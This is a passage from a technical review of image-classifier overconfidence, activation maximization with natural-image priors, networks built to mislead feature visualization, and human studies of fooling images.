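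Hein and colleagues also prove a contrasting result for RBF networks, which accounts for the 0% in the Gaussian experiment. In their version, the logit of class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training images, ‖x − xₗ‖ is the distance from the input to one of them, αₖₗ is a learned weight, and γ sets how quickly the response fades. Far from all the training images every exponential is close to zero. All the logits are then close to zero too, and softmax gives each of the K classes about 1/K.

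The theorem also specifies how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.6. Beyond it, no class can get more than 11% confidence. Doubling A to 200 only raises the distance to about 2.8.

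Classifiers can therefore avoid high confidence far from the data, but RBF networks have drawbacks. Goodfellow and colleagues' shallow RBF network had an average confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary MNIST test digits. They add that RBF units generalize poorly because a unit that responds only near one point tolerates little change in the image. They also found deeper RBF networks difficult to train.

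### From unbounded inputs to valid images

The ReLU theorem requires α to grow without limit, but pixel values cannot exceed 1, so Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images. Scaling up a noise image pushes it outside the valid range almost immediately, because the brightest of its hundreds of random values is already close to 1. The theorem also does not specify the distance at which confidence becomes high or which class wins.

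They tested how much this matters on normally trained networks. For each of 10,000 images of uniform noise, with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, they looked for the smallest factor of at least 1 by which they could multiply the image to raise the network's confidence to 99.9%. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1 and counted how many images still got more than 95% confidence. The four training sets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

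| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Still above 95% after clipping | Values at full brightness after clipping, at the median factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 33% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 90% |

The last column can be calculated from the factor alone. For example, if the factor is 8.1, every value above 1/8.1 ends up at full brightness, and 88% of uniform values are above that.

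Scaling raised confidence to 99.9% for every network, as the theorem predicts, including the networks that Hein and colleagues had specially trained to give low confidence on noise. The results after clipping are more relevant to fooling images, because the clipped images are valid pictures. But clipping moves an image off the ray, so the theorem no longer explains its confidence. On SVHN and the two CIFAR sets, the typical clipped image is mostly white with some scattered darker values. It resembles the single-colour images with a few altered pixels that Kumano and colleagues used, and the same networks might be confident about such images for reasons unrelated to distance from the data.

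Noise that starts out in the valid range is much less effective at fooling a network. Hein and colleagues also made smoothed noise images, half from uniform noise and half from training images with their pixels shuffled. Normally trained networks gave these an average confidence of 46% on MNIST, 61% on CIFAR-100, 72% on SVHN and 83% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a random test digit got a higher confidence than a random noise image 99.8% of the time, so a simple confidence threshold would have separated the two almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the test image got the higher confidence 83% of the time.

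A short search removed this protection. Hein and colleagues followed the gradient for 200 steps, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3, and the average confidence rose to 1.000 on all four training sets. The resulting images contain nothing resembling the training images. So within the range of valid pixels, optimization is what reliably produces near certainty, and a gradient search does it much faster than evolution.

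### Predictions that drift towards the average label

On many other unfamiliar inputs, confidence falls as the inputs differ more from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained convolutional networks on images and a transformer on product reviews, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by other users. To measure how much these inputs differed from the training data, they trained a separate small classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily it did so, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for ten equally common classes is a 10% probability for each.

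Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Features from unfamiliar inputs matched those layers' weights less well than features from training inputs did, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the network's constant terms, which were close to the average label. The pattern was similar in networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them.

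This is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and increase its size without limit. The inputs in Kang's experiments become less like the training data without becoming arbitrarily large, and the paper's mathematical analysis limits inputs to a norm of at most 1. For example, a sketch or a blurred photograph may have unfamiliar content but pixel values in the usual range.

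There were exceptions to the drift. When Kang and colleagues perturbed MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, the predictions moved further from the average label than those for the original digits, and the features grew instead of shrinking. They suggest that optimization makes the features match the weights better. Fooling images are also optimized, in their case for high confidence, so they are probably exceptions for the same reason. Another exception involved no optimization. When random black and white specks were added to photographs, the predictions of a network that estimated people's ages moved away from the average. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

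### Layer norm and transformers

The ReLU theorem does not cover transformers such as ViT-B/16, which are not linear within regions. One reason is layer norm, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides the result by their standard deviation. If an input becomes 100 times larger, the first layer's values and their standard deviation both become about 100 times larger, so the division cancels most of the increase.

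In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied how layer norm affects trained networks. They analyzed the mathematical limit of infinitely wide, fully connected networks that learn to predict a number by minimizing squared error. Without layer norm, some training sets lead to an expected output that is unbounded over the input space. With a single layer norm anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded over all inputs, whatever the training set. The result extends to other designs, including ones with attention, if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer norm.

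In a small experiment on finite networks with two hidden layers, the standard network's outputs continued in a straight line beyond the training data, while the outputs of the versions with layer norm levelled off. However, the bound depends on both the training process and the network's design. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer norm, some weights can fit a training set as well as others do and still give arbitrarily large outputs.

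A bounded output also does not guarantee low confidence. The networks in the theorem predict a single number and have no softmax. Even if the same bound held for logits, it could easily allow the lead of about 11.5 that guarantees 99% confidence with 1,000 classes. ViT-B/16 has layer norm in every block, and SPOOF still used valid images to fool it on nearly every class. Fooling images do not need the unlimited growth that the ReLU theorem depends on and layer norm removes.

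### Uncertainty about the weights

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the model could prevent high confidence far from the data. One such change is to account for uncertainty about the network's weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces each weight in the last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on its trained value. The width of the distribution depends on how sharply the training error rises when the weight changes. The prediction is an average over the possible weights. The method works on a network that has already been trained.

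With two classes, the lead of one class over the other now has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the confidence is approximately

σ(|m| / √(1 + πs²/8))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance, but so does s, and their ratio settles down. Suppose that m is 0.5 per unit of distance, as in the earlier example, and that s is also 0.5 per unit. The confidence is still 0.62 at a distance of 1, but it is only 0.82 at 10 and 0.83 at 20, and it never goes above 0.832.

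The theorem thus guarantees that confidence stays below some limit less than 1, but that limit may not be near the ideal value of one half. Wider distributions lower the limit, but they also reduce confidence on real images. In a test with two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by 100. Average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, while confidence on ordinary test images fell from 96.3% to 76.4%.

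The proof covers only two classes, and the experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for MNIST. A version with distributions over the weights of all layers, which needs more computation, reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%. The paper describes all the Bayesian methods as performing well on this kind of noise, which seems inconsistent with the last-layer method's 99.9% confidence on MNIST.

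The same three researchers addressed the limit itself in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). The confidence levels off above one half because the variance s² grows only with the square of the distance, so s grows at the same rate as m. They added a separate source of uncertainty with zero mean, which leaves the mean logits unchanged. Its variance is negligible near the training data and grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio of m to s then shrinks towards zero, and the confidence tends to one half for two classes or 1/K for K classes. This guarantee holds only in the limit far from the data and relies on the same Gaussian approximations, so it does not rule out high confidence on unrecognizable images within the valid range.

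### Certified low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a guarantee that also applies at specific distances. They combined an ordinary classifier with two estimates of how likely the input itself is. The first, p_in, describes images from the task, and the second, p_out, describes images in general, for which they used a collection of 80 million small pictures. With M classes and equal weight on the two sources, the probability of class y is

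p(y|x) = (s_y(x) · p_in(x) + p_out(x)/M) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

where s_y(x) is the usual softmax probability. If p_out is 100 times p_in, a softmax probability of 1 among ten classes becomes about 0.11. If p_in is 100 times p_out, it becomes 0.99.

Both estimates are mixtures of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein chose this simple model because they could control its values far from the data, which they could not do with more powerful generative models. During training they kept every Gaussian in p_out at least twice as wide as the widest in p_in. Far from the data, p_in therefore shrinks much faster than p_out, and every class probability tends to 1/M. Their theorem gives an explicit distance at which the probabilities are within any chosen tolerance of 1/M. The theorem holds even if the classifier inside is a ReLU network with a softmax probability close to 1.

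They also derived an upper bound on the confidence throughout a ball around any input. To test its usefulness, they took 200 uniform noise images for each of five training sets. Around each image they found the largest ball in which their model's confidence could not exceed 1.1 divided by the number of classes, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched these balls for inputs that would fool their model or others, counting a search as successful if a model's confidence exceeded its median on real test images. Against an ordinary network, the search succeeded for all 200 images on every training set. It never succeeded against their model.

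Ordinary networks had seemed safe on the original noise, which shows that a test on plain noise can establish little about the inputs near it. On CIFAR-10, a random test image got a higher confidence than a random noise image 96.8% of the time. The certified model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on some tasks, with a test error of 5.8% against 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% against 23.3% on CIFAR-100.

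The protection depends on the input having a low p_in. A Gaussian mixture describes photographs only crudely, and an unrecognizable image might share enough of their colours and coarse structure to get a high p_in. The softmax probability would then stay almost unchanged.

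## Maximizing a class score with and without natural-image priors

Researchers were using gradient ascent on pixels years before anyone made fooling images with it. They wanted a picture of what a unit in a network responds to, and they call the method activation maximization. It searches for the image

x* = arg max [s(x) − λR(x)]

where s(x) is the output of the chosen unit, such as the logit for "goose", R(x) is a penalty on images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets the penalty's weight. With λ at zero, nothing stops the search from ending in a fooling image. The penalty, or anything else that keeps the search close to how photographs look, is a natural-image prior.

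### From single units to ImageNet classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. A later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), credits them with posing the problem. They trained their networks without labels on MNIST digits and small patches of photographs. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images instead of using a penalty.

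Some limit of this kind is necessary because a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum w · x, which grows with the size of x and so has no maximum. If the norm of x must equal ρ, the maximum is at x = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the unit's weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so maximizing them requires a gradient search, which could end at many different peaks. Erhan and colleagues started from nine different noise images and were surprised that most searches led to roughly the same pattern.

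*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the method to the classes of an ImageNet network similar to AlexNet. It maximized the class logit minus λ‖x‖², starting from the average training image, which is the zero input for this network. If the logit were a weighted sum w · x, the optimal image would be w/(2λ), again a picture of the weights. The images produced from the actual network had some recognizable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often several in one image.

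### Why logits and softmax outputs give different images

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because a search on the softmax output can succeed by lowering the scores of other classes. The gradient of the softmax probability shows how:

∇pₖ = pₖ(∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ)

The sum is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, each weighted by its class's current probability. A change that raises every logit equally therefore leaves pₖ unchanged.

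Suppose a network has only two classes, "golden retriever" and "collie". Adding fur to the image raises both logits by 2, while adding a patch of odd texture leaves the retriever's logit unchanged and lowers the collie's by 1. A search that maximizes the retriever's logit would add the fur and ignore the texture. Maximizing the retriever's softmax output would do the opposite, even though a person would expect to see fur.

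The two searches also slow down at different points. With two classes, the gradient of the softmax probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. A search on the probability almost stops once p is close to 1, whatever the image looks like, whereas a search on the logit can keep adding evidence for the class. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the softmax output, and the results were not visually prominent. They took this as support for their explanation about the other classes, but the vanishing gradient could also explain it.

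### Near certainty without a penalty

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment on AlexNet to measure the network's confidence, which Simonyan's group had not reported. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, followed the gradient of the softmax output, and stopped when confidence reached 99.99%. Confidence reached that level quickly, and the images were mostly unrecognizable. The researchers then added increasingly strong priors.

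| Prior, applied at every step | Confidence | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | Mostly unrecognizable |
| Shrink all values by 1% | 98.6% on average | Some recognizable parts |
| Shrink by 0.1%, blur slightly, set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero | No average given | Slightly sparser |
| Shrink by 0.1%, blur more, take smaller gradient steps | Below 99% for many classes | Clearer in some cases |

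The values here are differences from the average image, so shrinking them pulls the picture back towards that average. The gradient steps are smaller in the last row, but the shrinking and blurring are not, so the prior has more influence relative to the classifier.

AlexNet's confidence fell as the images became clearer, so the image it scores highest is not the most recognizable picture of the class. But the drop was small in the second row, where the average of 98.6% is still far above AlexNet's typical confidence in photographs it classifies correctly. The researchers also relied on their own judgement that some images were clearer.

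The comparison with Simonyan's images does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Nguyen and colleagues maximized the softmax output instead of the logit. This may be partly why their unpenalized images are hard to recognize. Their searches also produced visibly different images for the same class when they changed the starting noise, unlike most of the searches in the 2009 experiments.

### Priors from decay to learned generators

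The weakest prior in common use is decay, the shrinking in the table. If a pixel's value stops contributing to the score, shrinking it by 1% per step reduces it to 37% of its size after 100 steps. Decay removes unneeded contrast, but it treats each pixel separately, so it doesn't distinguish static from a shape. For example, the pixel rows (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) both have a sum of squares of 3, so an L2 penalty treats them equally.

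Blurring does distinguish the two rows. It mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which turns the first row into a nearly even grey and leaves most of the second intact. But blurring also softens real edges.

Total variation avoids this drawback by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first row has a total variation of 5 and the second has 1. A gradual ramp from 0 to 1 also has a total variation of 1, so the penalty is the same for a sharp edge and a soft one. Total variation therefore favours flat areas with clear borders. Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to reconstruct images from a network's internal values. Yosinski, Clune and others combined several new priors in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) and got clearer pictures than earlier versions of the method.

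Random transformations also restrict the search. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a few pixels, and it may also rotate or rescale it. Over many steps, this amounts to maximizing the average score over all the transformed versions. The search therefore favors features such as ears, which are still recognizable after a small shift, over patterns that raise the score only when each pixel is in an exact position.

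Google's DeepDream, released in 2015, made this kind of image famous. It usually starts from a photograph and repeatedly changes it to increase the output of a chosen unit or whole layer. After enough rounds, animals and faces appear in pictures that had none. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's article *Feature Visualization* (2017) developed the approach into a standard tool for studying networks. A common implementation shifts, rescales and rotates the image, then shifts it again.

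The strongest prior is a second network, a generator trained to turn a short list of numbers h into a realistic image G(h). The search adjusts h instead of the pixels to maximize s(G(h)), so it can only find images that the generator can produce. Nguyen and other colleagues introduced this version in 2016, and many of their images look almost real. In 2017 they added a prior on h, which made the images more varied.

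### The classifier's knowledge and the prior's

A realistic picture of a baseball could reflect what the classifier has learned about baseballs or what the generator has learned. If a classifier responds only to red stitching on white, a search without a prior might produce only stitching, as in the evolved "baseball" image. A generator trained on photographs, where such stitching appears mostly on balls, would probably produce the whole ball. That picture would hide the classifier's reliance on stitching, which the fooling image would reveal.

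The weaker priors are less open to this objection. Decay, blur and random shifts contain no information about any class, so if a fox's ears appear in the picture for a fox class, they must have come from the classifier. But these priors still affect which of the classifier's features become visible. If a classifier relies on fine texture, blurring removes the texture from the picture, but the classifier still relies on it just as much.

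In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that once the search includes information about what makes an image look good, it is hard to separate the effects of the model from those of this prior. They propose changing the classifier instead of the search.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with adversarially trained ones. They maximized single units in the layer just before the logits, starting from photographs or noise, with no penalty, blur or random shifts. For the ordinary networks, the resulting images looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting image. For the adversarially trained networks, the images contained recognizable features, and maximizing the same unit from different starting points produced the same kind of feature. These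 features also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, which suggests that they were not artifacts of the optimization.

Random shifts and rotations improved the pictures from VGG16, an ordinary network, but the pictures remained much harder to recognize than those from the adversarially trained network.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same idea to generate images of whole classes. During training, they used seven gradient steps to search for the most damaging change to each image, up to a norm of 3. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, a change of that size shifts each number by about two of the 256 brightness levels. To generate an image, they started from a random picture and took 60 steps to raise the class score, keeping the total change within a norm of 40. The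 classifier's gradients remained useful much further from the starting image than the changes used in training.

The method uses a weak prior. Each starting picture came from a Gaussian distribution with the same average and correlations between pixels as the photographs of the class, at reduced resolution, so it already had typical colours and a rough layout. Engstrom and colleagues' searches, which started from noise, are better evidence that the recognizable features come from the classifier.

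Santurkar and colleagues evaluated the ImageNet images they generated with two standard measures. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary across images. Their images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real training images. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Their images scored 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

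They attribute the mismatch to the images being essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer between networks, so the images can raise the confidence of the classifier behind the Inception Score. The high score is thus poor evidence of realism. The pictures printed in the paper are still recognizable, although the classifier that produced them is only 45% accurate on ImageNet.

Searching with so little help can expose a classifier's shortcuts, as one failed experiment shows. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, using a different limit on the perturbations, and then tried to turn zebras into horses by raising the "horse" score. The search changed the background instead, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. A generator might well have produced a convincing horse and hidden this shortcut.

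Researchers disagree about why adversarial training has this effect. *MAGIC* (2022), which generates images with a mildly robust classifier, describes two conjectures, that the training makes the network learn more high-level features, or that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of realistic images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and got better images than with an ordinary classifier's gradients.

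These results don't settle what ordinary classifiers have learned. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to impose a human prior on a network's features. An image generated from an adversarially trained classifier may be faithful to that classifier, but the prior is now in the classifier's weights instead of the image search.

### Searching at many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got natural-looking images from ordinary models by changing how the search represents an image. They wrote it as a sum of components at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224:

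x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ))

Each Pᵣ is an r×r image, which the program enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The 1×1 component sets one colour for the whole image, and the 224×224 component controls individual pixels. The tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components together.

This representation can still produce any image, since the finest component could produce static by itself, but it changes the path of the search. Apart from the effect of tanh, each gradient step changes the picture by a sum of blurred copies of the pixel gradient, one for each resolution. Broad shapes appear in most of the copies and add up, while fine static appears in only a few. Large shapes therefore build up first, and the image can reach a high score before it contains much static.

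The models were versions of CLIP, so the target was a written description rather than one of a fixed set of classes. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, and the search made the image's list more similar to the description's. It took 100 steps, each averaged over 32 copies of the image with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise.

Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Adjusting pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Adding shifts, noise and two more CLIP models gave the picture some structure but left it incoherent. Adding the multi-resolution sum as well produced a natural-looking picture. According to the paper, neither the sum nor the random changes are enough alone, but a single CLIP model is.

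Fort and Whitaker conclude that all discriminative models contain the seeds of a generative one. The images support part of this. A sum over resolutions contains no information about volcanoes, so when the description mentions an eruption in Iceland and a plume of smoke appears, the plume must come from CLIP. The evidence that this holds for all models is much weaker. CLIP learned from captions, which describe far more than 1,000 class names do, and even some CLIP models gave poor images for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker also steered the search with extra phrases, for example by penalizing similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the description from appearing as text in the picture.

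Fort and Whitaker also found that the images have the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs, with power roughly inversely proportional to the square of the spatial frequency. This is weaker evidence about CLIP's knowledge, because adding up random pictures at many resolutions would also give more power to coarse detail. They say they have no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns.

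The result means that the same model can give a high score to both static and a recognizable scene, and the search method determines which one is found. An unrecognizable image therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing recognizable about the class. The model might also give static a high score even when the search finds a recognizable scene.

### Networks built to give misleading pictures

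Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, question whether activation maximization explains how networks process photographs at all. They first built networks whose pictures have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. In one experiment, they replaced a class unit of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, with a small circuit that computes

max(0, d − kz) + max(0, f + kz − k)

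Here f is the output of the original unit, say for feathers, and d is the output of an unrelated unit, say for donuts. A separate detector sets z to 1 if the input is a photograph and to 0 if it comes from activation maximization. The constant k is larger than either output. With f = 3, d = 8 and k = 100, a photograph gives 0 + 3 = 3, the normal feather response. An image from activation maximization gives 8 + 0 = 8, so the search maximizes the donut unit's output and produces an image of a donut.

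The detector was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because the search starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues applied the circuit to every class unit, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the search produce the Mona Lisa by replacing the donut unit with a stored picture.

A second method, which needs no detector, relies on the fact that activation maximization usually drives a unit far above the level that any photograph produces. Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero below that level and take over above it. Activation maximization then produced nearly identical pictures for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change.

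Adversarial training did not prevent either attack. The original detector still recognized 99.19% of inputs correctly when the pictures came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The second method needed a lower threshold, because some photographs activated this network's units more than the optimized pictures did. Accuracy then fell from 63.9% to 63.8%. The lower threshold suggests that optimized pictures are less extreme inputs for such a network than for an ordinary one.

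Both attacks require control over the network, so they matter mainly to an outside auditor inspecting someone else's model. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. For ten random classes, they compared each layer's response to optimized pictures with its response to photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the network, a class's optimized picture was about as similar to photographs of that class as to photographs of other classes. Its similarity to photographs of its own class rose only in the last third.

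A network can thus give a picture with recognizable features a high score through different internal processing than it uses for photographs. This is expected of a fooling image, and it suggests that a picture being recognizable to people is not enough to show that the network is working normally. A reviewer asked whether the pictures failed the test merely because they differ from the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues checked two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in those collections still caused much more similar activity than the optimized pictures did, except in the last few layers.

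### What a maximum can reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what a user can learn from maximizing a unit's output. Suppose the output always lies between 0 and 1, and a perfect search finds one input that gives exactly 0 and one that gives exactly 1. Guessing 0.5 for every other input will never be wrong by more than 0.5. No way of using these two inputs can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, even if the user knows that the function is a neural network.

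Knowing where a function has its minimum and maximum does not determine its values in between. For example, one function of a number x between 0 and 1 might stay near 0 until x is almost 1, then jump to 1. Another might jump almost to 1 immediately, then rise slowly. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is close to 0 and the second is close to 1.

The user can't be sure whether the output for a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum unless the function changes slowly enough across the whole input space and has a known limit on its rate of change. Geirhos and colleagues note that slow change is connected to adversarial robustness, so robust networks might be more predictable from their pictures, but their theorem does not establish this for any real network.

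The proof concerns the worst case. It shows that a misleading function exists for every set of extremes, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces one. Experiments with people suggest that the optimized pictures do carry some information. Borowski and colleagues found in 2021 that people who had seen a unit's optimized pictures could tell, more often than chance, which of two photographs activated it strongly. However, the photographs were extreme examples, and natural images helped people more than optimized ones did. Geirhos and colleagues reply that people can succeed on particular units but cannot know in advance which ones.

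They do not want researchers to abandon the method. They advise using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and also looking at photographs that activate the same unit. This offers limited protection against a dishonest developer. In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a network can change its optimized pictures without any added circuit, and Nanfack and colleagues changed which photographs activate a unit most while leaving its optimized picture the same.

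## Whether people can predict the labels given to fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues called some of their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but did not test this on other people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested the claim in eight experiments, reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In most of them, they told online participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. The participants then saw pictures that had caused such answers and guessed what the machine had called them.

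### Eight guessing experiments

Seven of the experiments recruited 200 people each, and one recruited 400. Four experiments used the same 48 CPPN images that had fooled AlexNet. In the simplest, people saw an image with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People might predict the labels just by matching colours. An orange-yellow blob, for example, suggests "bagel" more than "pinwheel". Zhou and Firestone therefore asked people to choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, instead of between its first choice and a random label. For the blob, the second choice was "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the images.

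A harder version of the task showed all 48 labels at once. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The results hardly changed when another group saw the same images and labels but was asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

A fifth experiment used eight of the directly encoded images, which look like static. All eight stayed on the screen, and on each trial people saw a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins and picked the static that matched best. They picked the image the machine had given that label 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

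The remaining three experiments used perturbed images: handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading texture. People guessed the machine's wrong answer more often than chance in all three. Zhou and Firestone didn't test perturbations as faint as the one that makes a machine label a panda a "gibbon", and they doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that image.

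### Two ways of counting the same answers

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people, and how many images, showed above-chance agreement with the machine. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) instead used the published data to calculate average agreement, the share of images on which a typical person matched the machine.

| Task | Average agreement | Chance | People above chance | Images above chance |
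|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% | 79% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% | 81% |
| Eight static images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% | 100% |
| Perturbed digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 73.5% | 50% | 87% | 100% |
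| Objects with a misleading texture | 59.6% | 50% | 83% | 78% |

The third row shows how far apart the two measures can be. With 48 labels and 48 images, guessing produces one match on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted people with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if everyone guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so this rule would count roughly 45% of them (26 + 37/2) as above chance.

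The observed figure of 88% is far above 45%, so the images gave people some information about the labels. But the typical person matched only about five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched half of them. When people were guessing the machine's label, AlexNet's label ranked ninth on average among their answers, compared with about 24th if they had answered at random.

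The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* applied a stricter standard, counting only people who had more matches than luck could plausibly explain. That standard was met by 81% of people in the simplest experiment, 31% when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, and 47% with 48 labels. Luck alone would produce at most 2.5% in each case.

For the static images the figure was only 8%, mostly because there were so few trials. A person had to match at least five of the eight to count, and only about one in 800 would do so by guessing independently on each trial. But the trials were not really independent, because the same eight images were always visible and people could rule out the ones they had already used. A line fitted to the results rises from about 23% agreement on the first trial to 35% on the last. Zhou and Firestone attribute the rise to practice, but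 elimination could also produce it. Neither explains why agreement was already well above the 12.5% expected by chance at the start.

The blog post also found that people in the perturbed-digit experiment answered "8" for a large share of the images, whatever the network's label was. Their small advantage over chance is therefore weak evidence that they could tell what the network had mistaken each digit for.

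### How the other labels change the result

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colours and simple shapes to eliminate labels. They took ten of the 48 CPPN images and gave people four labels to choose from for each. One group of 100 people saw the network's label with three random alternatives. For another 100, the researchers chose alternatives that shared some visible feature with the image. One image that the network labels "volcano", for example, contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

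People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with the random alternatives and 28.5% of the time with the chosen ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had given its label more than 99% confidence even though its classes included all of these alternatives and hundreds of others. An orange curve is apparently enough for the network to pick "volcano", but it only lets people narrow the answer down to several orange or curved things.

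This test risks being circular, because the researchers picked the alternatives that looked best to them and then found that other people also thought they were good matches. They acknowledge this and do not claim that agreement would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The drop from 49.8% to 28.5% still shows that success in these tasks depends heavily on how poor the alternatives are.

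Zhou and Firestone used AlexNet's second choice in a test meant to deal with this problem, and concluded that people could see "deeper features" than colour. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the second choice may not be the alternative that people find most tempting. When a network gives its first choice a probability of more than 99%, its second choice gets less than 1%, and the ranking of such small probabilities may have little to do with what an image looks like.

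### How the choice of images changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues published five evolved images for each class. For ten of the classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five images looked most and least like the class. They then tested two new groups of 100 people on the selected images, using random labels as the alternatives to the network's label. Agreement with the network was far above chance for the images that looked most like their class and significantly below chance for those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both sets.

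If people and the network represented a class in the same way, people should have agreed with the network about equally often on different images of that class. In the reviews and replies published with the paper, the researchers give the example of "tile roof", for which agreement was 75% on one image and about 17% on another.

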